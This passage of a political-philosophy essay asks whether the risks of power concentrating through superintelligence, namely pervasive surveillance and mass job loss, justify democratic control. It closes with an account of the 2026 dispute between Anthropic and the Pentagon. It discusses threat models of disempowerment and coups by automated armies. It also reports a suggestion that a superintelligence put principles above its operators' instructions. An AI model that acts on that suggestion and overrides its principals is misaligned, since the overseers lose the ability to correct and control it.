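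People who already have the vote would not automatically lose it, but a coup could take it away. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson consider coups, which elites support when democracy costs them more than overthrowing it would. If democracy costs the elite 20 units a year and repression would cost 1, a successful coup saves them 19 a year. A coup that cost 100 would pay for itself in a little over five years, or sooner if AI made it cheaper.

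### Does anyone have to intend it?

Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI, but they disagree about how much depends on what powerful people want.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits and can affect whether they stay in power. A government that taxes workers earns more if they are healthy and well educated, so it builds schools. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, schools would not increase it. Parents might still prefer a human teacher, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for one.

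Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Saudi Arabia, oil provides about 75 per cent. If rich countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies to a similar extent, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

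They attribute much of the damage to competition, because a state that taxed its AI companies to support everyone could fall behind one that did not. They borrow a historical parallel from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became more equal. An army of machines that only a few could afford would be more like bronze.

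*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over governments and markets without anyone intending it. People exert this influence openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have it because governments and markets depend on human workers. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without human workers. Companies and ministries will hand work to AI because it does the work better and because those that hold back will lose to those that do not, so each decision may be sensible.

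The result might look like good government. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, in which elections continue but decide little. Politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

State support would not solve this problem and might make part of it worse. If people live on payments from the state instead of paying taxes to it, the state gains economic power over them. The government no longer needs money from its critics, and they have to worry about losing their monthly payments.

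Carvalho falls between these two accounts. He writes that his scenario is "not a conspiracy" and that power builds up through short-sighted adaptation, but he expects elites to choose to undo public education, health care and pensions once they no longer need workers. He imagines a rich family that owns a factory and today sells the cars it makes, pays tax on the profits and spends the rest on food, cooks and gardeners, which generates more tax. With advanced AI, the family could instead make robots to grow its food and run its house, so it would not need workers even to the extent that feudal lords needed peasants to feed them. Nobody would buy or sell anything, so there would be little to tax.

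*Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing an automated society, describes a more deliberate version, in which a commander seizes power with a fully automated army, which has no soldiers who could refuse orders.

The disagreement about intent affects which remedies could work. If the danger comes from a few people who want power, keeping them from gaining control would help. If it comes from competition, a decent leader who spends money on ordinary people may lose out to one who does not. But a controller with no serious rivals could be kind without that risk. Competition therefore explains the harm best when there are several controllers, and intent matters more as one group's control becomes more complete.

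Carvalho says that democratic institutions could break down however concentrated the AI industry is, because owners would stop needing workers even if many companies competed to sell them AI. In the worst cases that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the rulers lose their influence too, and nobody is left in control.

### What oil states suggest

No state has ever been able to do without human labour, so Drago and Laine use the closest comparison, states that depend on oil revenue. Such states can raise money without taxing many people, and they often have autocratic governments and poor citizens. Economists and political scientists call this pattern the resource curse.

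In his 2001 paper *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those which relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, describes the paper as a landmark. Ross suggested three explanations. First, governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which makes people less inclined to demand a say. Second, they can pay for stronger security forces. Third, oil can make a country rich without the spread of education and skilled jobs that helps people to organise.

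Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia already had a king when it found oil, so comparing it with Denmark tells us little about the oil's effect. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over much longer periods to see whether each became less democratic as it came to depend more on natural resources. They found no such tendency, and in some of their results greater dependence was associated with more democracy.

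Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that these long periods cover two eras. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic, but only from about 1980.

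Their explanation fits the bargaining argument well, since oil could free rulers from depending on their citizens only once rulers received the money. But Andersen and Ross divided the data this way after others had found no effect over the whole period, so the result is less convincing than a successful prediction would have been. It also mainly concerns countries that were already autocracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

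Norway is the best-known example. It had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. This is good evidence that a democracy can survive a huge windfall. But oil brings in only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue. Norwegians still do most of the country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army, so the government depends on them in ways that superintelligence might end.

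Oman and Equatorial Guinea offer a closer test of what rulers do when they can choose. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of the two countries by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

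Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's built generous welfare states because they feared revolt. If they are right, Oman is a less reassuring example than it looks, because the sultan might have kept the oil money, as the president of Equatorial Guinea did, if he hadn't had rebels to worry about. Drago and Laine doubt that rebels could put the same pressure on a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every serious threat and use cheap drones against any uprising that began.

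The smaller Gulf monarchies may be the closest existing case. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners with no political rights do most of the work, so the rulers depend much less on their own citizens' labour. Those citizens mostly live well but have little say in government. Their example counts against the prediction that people whose work nobody needs will end up destitute, but it doesn't suggest that they will have power. It is also limited by the small number of citizens. The foreign workers are treated far less generously even though the rulers need them, apparently because they are easy to replace and deport.

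Oil is probably a milder case than AI because it runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work, and because somebody has to pump it and guard the wells. Drago and Laine therefore expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Their prediction is plausible, but it extends a disputed finding to a situation no country has experienced.

### Votes, courts and habits

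Citizens have sources of power other than their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies protect them better than almost any other group because they vote in large numbers. Changing ideas about fairness probably explain women's suffrage better than fear of revolution does. Even where rulers first granted a right out of fear, people may come to value it for its own sake.

Pensioners, however, have allies. Most workers expect to grow old and have parents who already are, so they have reasons to keep pensions generous. If almost nobody worked, the unemployed would be the majority and would need fewer allies to win elections. But they would also have fewer allies among the people who carry out the government's decisions. Court orders take effect only because officials, police officers and soldiers obey them, and the machines that replaced these people might obey the president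 instead.

Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but think incentives shape societies more in the long run. They may be right about farming and industry, where the changes took generations. Democratic habits might also last for generations after labour is no longer needed, which would give people time to write new rules, but a single leader who does not share those habits could stage a coup before they do.

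The objection that strong courts and elections would protect citizens is partly about an earlier step in the argument, whether a few people could gain control at all. By definition, control is concentrated only once votes and courts have failed to restrain it. Courts and elections have the best chance of preventing that while governments still need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders.

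### Why generosity might be cheap

A more hopeful reply is that superintelligence could make an economy so rich that its owners would hardly notice the cost of supporting everyone else, and so would not need to be especially generous to do it. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output and everyone except the owners lives on 60 of them. If output grows fifty-fold, to 5,000, the owners could maintain everyone else's old standard of living for 1.2 per cent of output, or double it for 2.4 per cent.

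But people do not always give, even when they can easily afford to. Rich countries together give less than 0.5 per cent of their national income in foreign aid, although their citizens are often dozens of times richer than the people who receive it. Owners might give more to people in their own country, whom they see and may be related to. Still, 1.2 per cent would be more than twice the share that rich countries give now.

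Growth would also take time. At 18 per cent a year, the rate that Korinek and Suh's model eventually reaches after full automation, an economy would take almost 24 years to grow fifty-fold. After five years, it would have only slightly more than doubled, and supporting everyone at their old standard of living would take about a quarter of output. Drago and Laine expect growth fast enough to pay for a widespread basic income only once general-purpose robots arrive. Office workers could lose their jobs well before then.

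Land, energy and raw materials would not all become fifty times more plentiful, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for them. An owner could give away medical advice or films at almost no cost, but giving away farmland that would otherwise hold a profitable data centre means giving up that profit, however rich the owner is.

Abundance also protects people better when ownership is spread out. Suppose each owner independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusing to give anything. If one owner holds everything, support depends on that person's character, and there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone else gets nothing. If ten owners hold equal shares, nine of them would give on average, and everyone else would almost certainly receive more than half of the planned support. The real difference would be smaller, because owners might copy one another or wait for the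 others to pay.

Drago and Laine agree that abundance would soften the effects of inequality and lost power. But they argue that greed has no natural limit, and that people should worry about whether any arrangement in which they have no power will last. Even a permanently generous owner would leave people in what Bales calls domination. Cheap generosity is therefore a serious answer to the fear of mass poverty, but it doesn't restore people's ability to bargain.

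### Rivals within the elite

Elites are rarely united. In nineteenth-century Britain, the parties competed for advantage as they extended the vote, and some economists attribute that extension mainly to divisions within the elite. The owners of AI might likewise quarrel with governments or with one another, and seek public support.

A faction asks for public support only if the public has something to offer, such as votes in an election or, in past civil wars, soldiers. A faction with an automated army would gain little from volunteers, so rivalry between factions helps citizens most where elections still decide who governs. Elites who fear one another may also agree to obey independent courts for their own protection. Those courts might protect ordinary people as well, or they might protect only the elites.

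A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* on the web forum LessWrong doubts that a few owners would ever settle into a stable arrangement. The reader argues that if AI can do every job, it can also do the jobs in companies capable of creating military, chemical or biological threats, and that many parties will be pushing for still more capable systems. This is a good reason to doubt that an oligarchy would be permanent and peaceful, but it is little comfort to citizens. Instability among people with such weapons could hurt everyone, and the danger might make the public more willing to let one group take charge.

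### One harm without the other

Pervasive surveillance and mass job loss could occur separately, so we can separate their effects in the earlier example. Suppose surveillance cuts the cost of policing from 10 to 1 and the chance of a successful uprising from one in two to one in ten. Suppose automation eliminates the 20 in lost production and reduces the damage from an uprising from 60 to 10.

| Situation | Cost of repression | Cost of ignoring protest | Largest concession worth making |
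|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Surveillance with full employment | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Job loss without surveillance | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On these invented numbers, either change alone would make the elite refuse the original demand, which cost 20. Adding the second change makes a smaller difference than the first did, but it could still determine whether everyone is fed and housed. If that costs 4, a selfish elite would pay for it under either change alone but not under both.

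The example probably understates what workers could win under surveillance. In it, workers can apply pressure only by protesting, but a nurse can leave for a better-paid job without planning anything in secret. If many workers do the same, employers have to raise wages even without a strike. A government may also want people to study, take initiative and stay in the country, and it cannot easily get good results by forcing them. People in such a country might be well paid but have little political freedom. Surveillance could also weaken workers' bargaining power if employers shared lists of troublemakers or knew the lowest pay each person would accept.

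Without surveillance, people who had lost their jobs could still meet in private, spread news of abuses and plan protests, and they would have plenty of time to do so. They could not stop production by refusing to work, but they could block roads or occupy buildings. Their success would depend heavily on whether they could still vote. In 1932 thousands of American veterans, many of them unemployed, camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus for their service in the First World War. The army drove them out, but Congress approved the payment in 1936, over President Roosevelt's veto. The veterans could apply little pressure by refusing to work, but they could vote, and members of Congress faced an election that year.

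## Whether the two harms support democratic control

Pervasive surveillance and mass job loss would both leave ordinary people weaker against whoever controls a superintelligence. It follows that the public should be in charge only if democratic control would reduce these harms, or if people are entitled to it even when it would not. It also depends on what kind of democratic control they would get. Many people go straight from the harms to the conclusion. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, for example, lists mass surveillance and job displacement among its reasons for making control of advanced AI a central political demand.

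### Four kinds of democratic control

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four aims that people describe with that phrase. The first is to let more people use AI, as Stability AI did by releasing an image generator that runs on home computers. The second is to let more people build it, as when over 1,000 volunteers around the world developed the language model BLOOM. The third is to share the profits. The fourth is to give the people affected some influence over how companies and governments develop, use and share AI.

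Seger and colleagues argue that the fourth takes precedence, because the public might not want the other three. A system that discovers drugs can also discover poisons, so voters may prefer to license only a few laboratories to use it. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. He was defending his company's decision to publish its models. Publishing them spreads control of the technology but does not settle who should make such decisions. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* likewise describes wider access as only part of democracy, which also needs a fair and equal way to make collective decisions.

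For a superintelligence, there are four main arrangements to consider:

| Arrangement | How it would work | Who might escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Government ownership | A public body owns and runs the system | Officials whose work elected politicians cannot check |
| Regulation by elected bodies | Private owners run the system under rules that a legislature sets | Owners who are too rich or secretive to regulate |
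| Direct public decisions | Citizens decide particular questions in referendums, or in assemblies chosen by lot | Whoever writes the questions or carries out the decisions |
| Spread ownership or use | Everyone owns shares, or can run a system of their own | Whoever buys up the shares or has far more computing power |

Consulting the public is not enough for democratic control. Meta has run a near-global series of public deliberations on difficult questions about its products, but a company that can ignore the answers is still in control. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) use Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of participation", which runs from manipulation at the bottom, through token consultation, to real decision-making power at the top. They argue that real control would include the option to refuse to have a system built at all.

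### Whether accountable rulers do less harm

The instrumental argument defends democracy by its results:

1. A small group with unchecked control of a superintelligence might watch everyone and leave most people poor.
2. Rulers do less harm to people who can remove or overrule them.
3. Democratic control would let people remove or overrule whoever runs the superintelligence.
4. No alternative would prevent as much harm at a similar cost.
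5. So control should be democratic.

History gives the second premise reasonable support. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has had a major famine. In *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), the political scientist Christian Davenport found that democracies generally repress their people less, although this effect is less reliable during violent conflict. The evidence on redistribution is weaker. *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, found that democracies collect more tax as a share of national income but found no consistent effect on inequality. All these governments also needed workers and soldiers, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint came from elections.

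Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, offer a reason to share power that does not depend on this history. Most people, they suggest, would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none, even though both options give them control over one life on average. So while nobody knows who will control a superintelligence, even the leading developers have a selfish reason to agree to share power. They lose that reason as they become confident of gaining control themselves, so an agreement is easier to reach early than late.

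The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, point out that people who value democracy only for its results have to give it up if something else works better. A committee of experts advised by a superintelligence might manage the economy better than a parliament. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, suggest that neither expert rule nor pure democracy may be enough, and favour combining expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

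### Unaccountable power in kind hands

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for democracy that does not depend on results. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because the slave can do things only as long as the master lets him. Applied to a superintelligence, the argument from domination is:

1. Anyone who can watch people or cut off their income at will, without answering to them, dominates them.
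2. Domination wrongs people even if they are treated well.
3. The wrong ends only when the people subject to the power share effective control over it.
4. The unaccountable controllers of a superintelligence would have this power over nearly everyone.
5. So those people should share control of it.

Controllers could have this kind of power without threatening anyone. The philosopher Seth Lazar, quoted in Veitch (2025), *Algorithmic A-Legality*, writes that algorithms which connect people also determine what they can say or do to one another. A messaging service that decides whose posts reach whom has power over friendships and political campaigns, and its users may not notice. A superintelligence that handled messages, payments and public services would give its controllers this power over most of the ways people deal with each other. Lazar argues that we should ask what power is used for,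 how it is used and who has the right to use it. Even if the controllers had good intentions, we would still need to ask how they used their power and whether they had the right to use it.

Some evidence suggests that people value having a say even when they don't use it. Wielinga and Buijsman describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought the process was fairer when they could discuss and change the division, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that people may simply have discovered that the division was already good. They also draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who holds that a just society lets people help determine what they do and under what conditions.

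Donahue adds in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that rule by the most knowledgeable, including AI, would deny a people the chance of collective moral achievement. On this view, citizens who vote to end poverty achieve something they would not achieve if a machine ended it for them.

Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think a power makes people less free only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If they are right, the argument from domination adds little to the instrumental one.

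### The benevolent company

Suppose one company controls a superintelligence that does nearly all the work. The company watches nobody, and it pays every adult £30,000 a year. But it can stop anyone's payments whenever it likes, and no court or government can make it continue.

Nobody in this society is poor or under surveillance, so the only instrumental objection is the risk that this will change. That risk could be large. If each year brings a 2 per cent chance that a new chief executive will end the payments, the chance that they will end within 30 years is about 45 per cent. But if the company could prove that the risk was zero, the instrumental objection would no longer apply.

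The objection from domination would remain. A woman might want to publish an article criticising the company. It has never punished a critic, but it could cut off her income and start reading her messages, and nobody could help her. If she tones down the article to be safe, the company has influenced her without doing anything. Even if she publishes it unchanged, she depends on the company's tolerance.

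The company has this hold over her because she has no other way to earn a living. A rich aunt who sends her niece £30,000 a year can also stop whenever she likes, but a niece with a good job can manage without the money. Mass job loss would therefore make people much more vulnerable to anyone who supports them, however generous that person is.

A contract that an independent court could enforce would make the woman's income secure without a public vote, though the company's control would then no longer be fully concentrated. An annual public vote on the payments would also end the company's control over her income, but if most voters disliked her article, they could cut off the payments. To criticise both the company and the majority safely, she needs a right to the income that neither can easily take away.

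She might still prefer the company to some democracies. If the only democratic alternative guaranteed her £15,000 a year, she could reasonably decide that the extra money from the company was worth the insecurity. The argument from domination gives her a reason to want a say, but it cannot show that having one is worth whatever she would have to give up for it.

### Elected governments that watch

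Democracies have run mass surveillance themselves. Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans and obtaining emails and other messages from American internet companies. It got the messages under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. Section 702 lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the government also collects messages that Americans exchange with them. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched this material more than 278,000 times, including for the names of protesters and of 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

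Elected politicians approved much of this. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, a proposal to require officials to get a warrant before searching the material for Americans' messages failed in the House of Representatives on a tie, 212 to 212. Veitch quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that a law can give someone full authority to act and still leave them free to act arbitrarily.

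Secrecy made the problem worse, since voters cannot punish a government for what they don't know about. Three months before the first Snowden stories, the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. In 2015, after the disclosures, an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the phone-records programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Democratic institutions corrected one programme but left the other in place, and they acted only after a leak. Such a leak would be less likely if AI had replaced most of the agency's staff.

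Voters may also support surveillance when it mostly affects other people. A programme that watches 5 per cent of the population and makes the rest feel slightly safer could easily win a referendum. After the attacks of September 2001, New York's police sent informers and plainclothes officers into Muslim neighbourhoods, cafés and mosques. The elected mayor, Michael Bloomberg, defended the police. A senior officer later testified that the unit which mapped these neighbourhoods had produced no leads that started a terrorism investigation.

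Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) argue in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* that democracy is more than majority voting. A constitutional right against search without individual suspicion would protect a small minority because a court can enforce it no matter how many people want the search. Such rights also help keep elections fair. A government that can read the opposition's messages will know its plans and weaknesses, so voters will find it harder to vote out the people watching them.

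A determined enough majority could still amend the constitution or ignore the courts. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that no political system can free people from the power of enough fellow citizens acting together. He may be right that some domination is unavoidable. But an official who can search someone's messages this afternoon has much more power over her than millions of people who would have to campaign openly for years to change a constitution.

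### Job loss with everyone voting

Competition alone could cause mass job loss, so having the vote would not prevent it. Voters would probably do better to tax the new wealth than to ban automation, so the case for democratic control here is mainly about whether people who lose their wages receive another income.

Growth could make that income cheap to provide, just as it could make generosity cheap for private owners. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine an economy so productive that 5 per cent of its output could give everyone in the world $40,000 a year, along with excellent health care and other services. Paying the cash alone to today's population would require world output to grow more than fifty-fold. A basic income might discourage people from working, but that would matter far less when machines did most of the work.

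Democratic control does not make an income secure. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but not the dividend. In 2016 the elected governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Most Alaskans had other income, but people who lived entirely on such a payment would have to worry about every budget, much as they would worry that the benevolent company might cut their payments.

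Owning shares might give people more security, but only if they kept them. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen soon owned much of the country's industry. Shares in a superintelligence would protect people better if the law stopped anyone from buying a majority, or if people had a right to dividends for life and could not sell that right.

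Companies could also promise to share their profits. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Seger and colleagues describe, a company would bind itself to give away a meaningful part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1 per cent of world output (over $1 trillion a year at today's level). Someone must be able to enforce such a promise, so it would work best if companies made it before any of them became too powerful to sue.

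### A state or an owner out of reach

Some people want the US government to lead a project to build superintelligence, as it led the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a project could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. If the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over every foreign army, as supporters of a race to build it believe, it would also give the few people who ran it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home. That would make a coup much easier. To win the race, they would have to build the system quickly and in secret, so the public could not have a say. Katzke and Futerman fear that, without effective limits on such power, the best possible outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

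The original Manhattan Project supports the worry about secrecy. Most members of Congress approved its money without knowing what it was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. But in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. It could do so because the generals and scientists obeyed the law, and because an atomic bomb is of little use for governing a country. The controllers of a superintelligence could use it to run the police and the civil service, and might see little reason to hand it over.

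Katzke and Futerman address their argument to people who already believe a superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. If it gave only a modest advantage, a coup would be less likely. Even so, their argument is a good reason not to treat a government project as democratic just because voters elected the government. They suggest a superintelligence should put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions.

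Veitch gives a different reason why private owners may be beyond democratic control. He argues that existing democracies cannot control the power of AI because they already fail to control private wealth, and that this failure is part of their design. The American constitution gave people votes but protected property so strongly that voters had little power over owners. He also notes that the European Union's AI law does not apply to systems used for military, defence or national security purposes. These exemptions exclude some of the surveillance most relevant here.

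Veitch is probably right that ordinary elections would not be enough to restrain the owners of a superintelligence. But democracies with private property differ greatly in how they treat wealth. For example, taxes and benefits reduce inequality considerably more in Denmark than in the United States. Veitch also believes that authoritarian states could not control AI, so his argument does not favour them over democracies. Part of his concern is about AI that acts on its own rather than AI that obeys a few people. His criticism is most useful as a warning about timing, because elected governments have leverage over developers while they still need permits and electricity for their data centres.

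### Against more participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He gives five reasons:

1. AI does not create the kind of power that requires democratic approval.
2. Governments already have institutions that can deal with it.
3. Participation takes resources, which can itself lead to injustice.
4. Public decisions can overlook moral problems and create new ones.
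5. Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that people complain about.

Himmelreich's first objection seems weak when applied to a superintelligence controlled by a few. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain it, he accepts that coercion, pervasive effects or involvement in a shared system of cooperation can justify the burdens of participation, but denies that AI adds any of these. They reply that people cannot opt out of AI in medicine, finance or the courts, and that this is a form of coercion. This stretches the usual meaning of the word, but a superintelligence that helped police a country would be coercive in the ordinary sense. If it also did most of the country's work, its effects would be pervasive.

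A more serious objection is that participation takes a lot of time. If 250 million adults each spent an hour a week on decisions about AI, they would use 13 billion hours a year, the equivalent of 6.5 million full-time jobs. People would have more spare time after mass job loss, but the confident and well educated might still dominate the discussion. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore prefer to involve representative groups instead of everybody. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but they consider eight common sceptical arguments to be misconceptions.

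Himmelreich wants to make existing government departments and agencies more democratic, and he does not oppose democratic control as such. So his paper counts against constant referendums on AI, but it is compatible with regulation by elected bodies and may even support it.

### People without a vote

The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. Even if American voters had perfect control over an American superintelligence, everyone else would have no say in it. Section 702 already allows officials to target foreigners abroad but not Americans. Both arguments for democratic control therefore also apply to foreigners. Politicians have little electoral reason to avoid harming them, and the system could dominate them as it could citizens.

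Job loss would also cross borders. Suppose an American system replaces a call-centre worker in Manila. The profits go to the United States, where voters can tax them and pay themselves a basic income, but the worker cannot vote for a share. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn use the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk of creating a superintelligence, so they argue that she should in fairness receive some of the benefits. If one country became rich enough, they add, 0.1 per cent of its output might be enough to give everyone in the world an excellent life, and the most important thing would be to ensure that it gave something.

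Foreigners can sometimes protect themselves through their own institutions. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending Europeans' data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance in court. American companies wanted European customers, so the ruling put pressure on the US government to offer more protection. Poorer countries have much less business to withhold. Seger and colleagues discuss an assembly chosen by lot from the whole world. Such an assembly could at least represent people in poorer countries, but the country that owned the superintelligence would have to agree to obey its decisions.

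### Which control for which harm

The danger of surveillance is the strongest argument for regulation by elected bodies, combined with rights that independent courts enforce. It is a weak argument for government ownership, because the state would then have both the system and the police to act on what it found. A separate owner can sometimes refuse to help, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance, but it needs courts that can protect it. Referendums are a poor way to decide whom to watch, since the people under suspicion will usually be outnumbered. Giving everyone their own system could help people defend their privacy, but it would also help many more people spy.

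Mass job loss is a more direct argument for giving people a secure share of the income than for giving them control over the system. A tax on the owners could provide this income, as could shares that people cannot sell, but someone has to be able to make the owners pay. The public therefore needs at least enough control over a superintelligence to stop its owners from using it to avoid the tax. The case for government ownership is stronger for job loss than for surveillance because the profits would go straight to the state. The drawback is that the government would then depend less on its citizens.

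Constitutional rights can do some things that voting cannot. They can protect people most voters dislike, keep the government from spying on its opponents before an election, and guarantee a minimum income from one budget to the next. They can also protect foreigners if the law covers them. But rights cannot replace voting, especially on questions of money. A constitution can promise everyone enough to live on, but people will disagree about how much that is, and the amount will have to change as rents rise and the economy grows.

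## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government responded by trying to exclude the company from all federal work. Both sides could claim to be defending democracy. The government wanted officials who answered to an elected president to decide what the armed forces could do, and Anthropic, though unelected, wanted to keep a limit that would protect citizens from those officials.

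### Two restrictions

Much of this account comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for these agencies allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

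In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also argued that even a perfectly reliable system would make possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

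Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", a supplier too dangerous to use. Alternatively, it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

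Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep its contracts with other agencies but not sign new ones with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

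### Two laws, two rulings

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government had justified its actions in a four-page memo by claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later abandoned that claim because Anthropic has no access to its models once the Pentagon has installed them. Officials had also acted as if they did not believe it. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and the official who wrote the memo told Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal.

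Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that the law behind this designation covers sabotage by an "adversary", and that a supplier which openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

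The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, for the majority, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

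Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She wrote in her dissent that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law.

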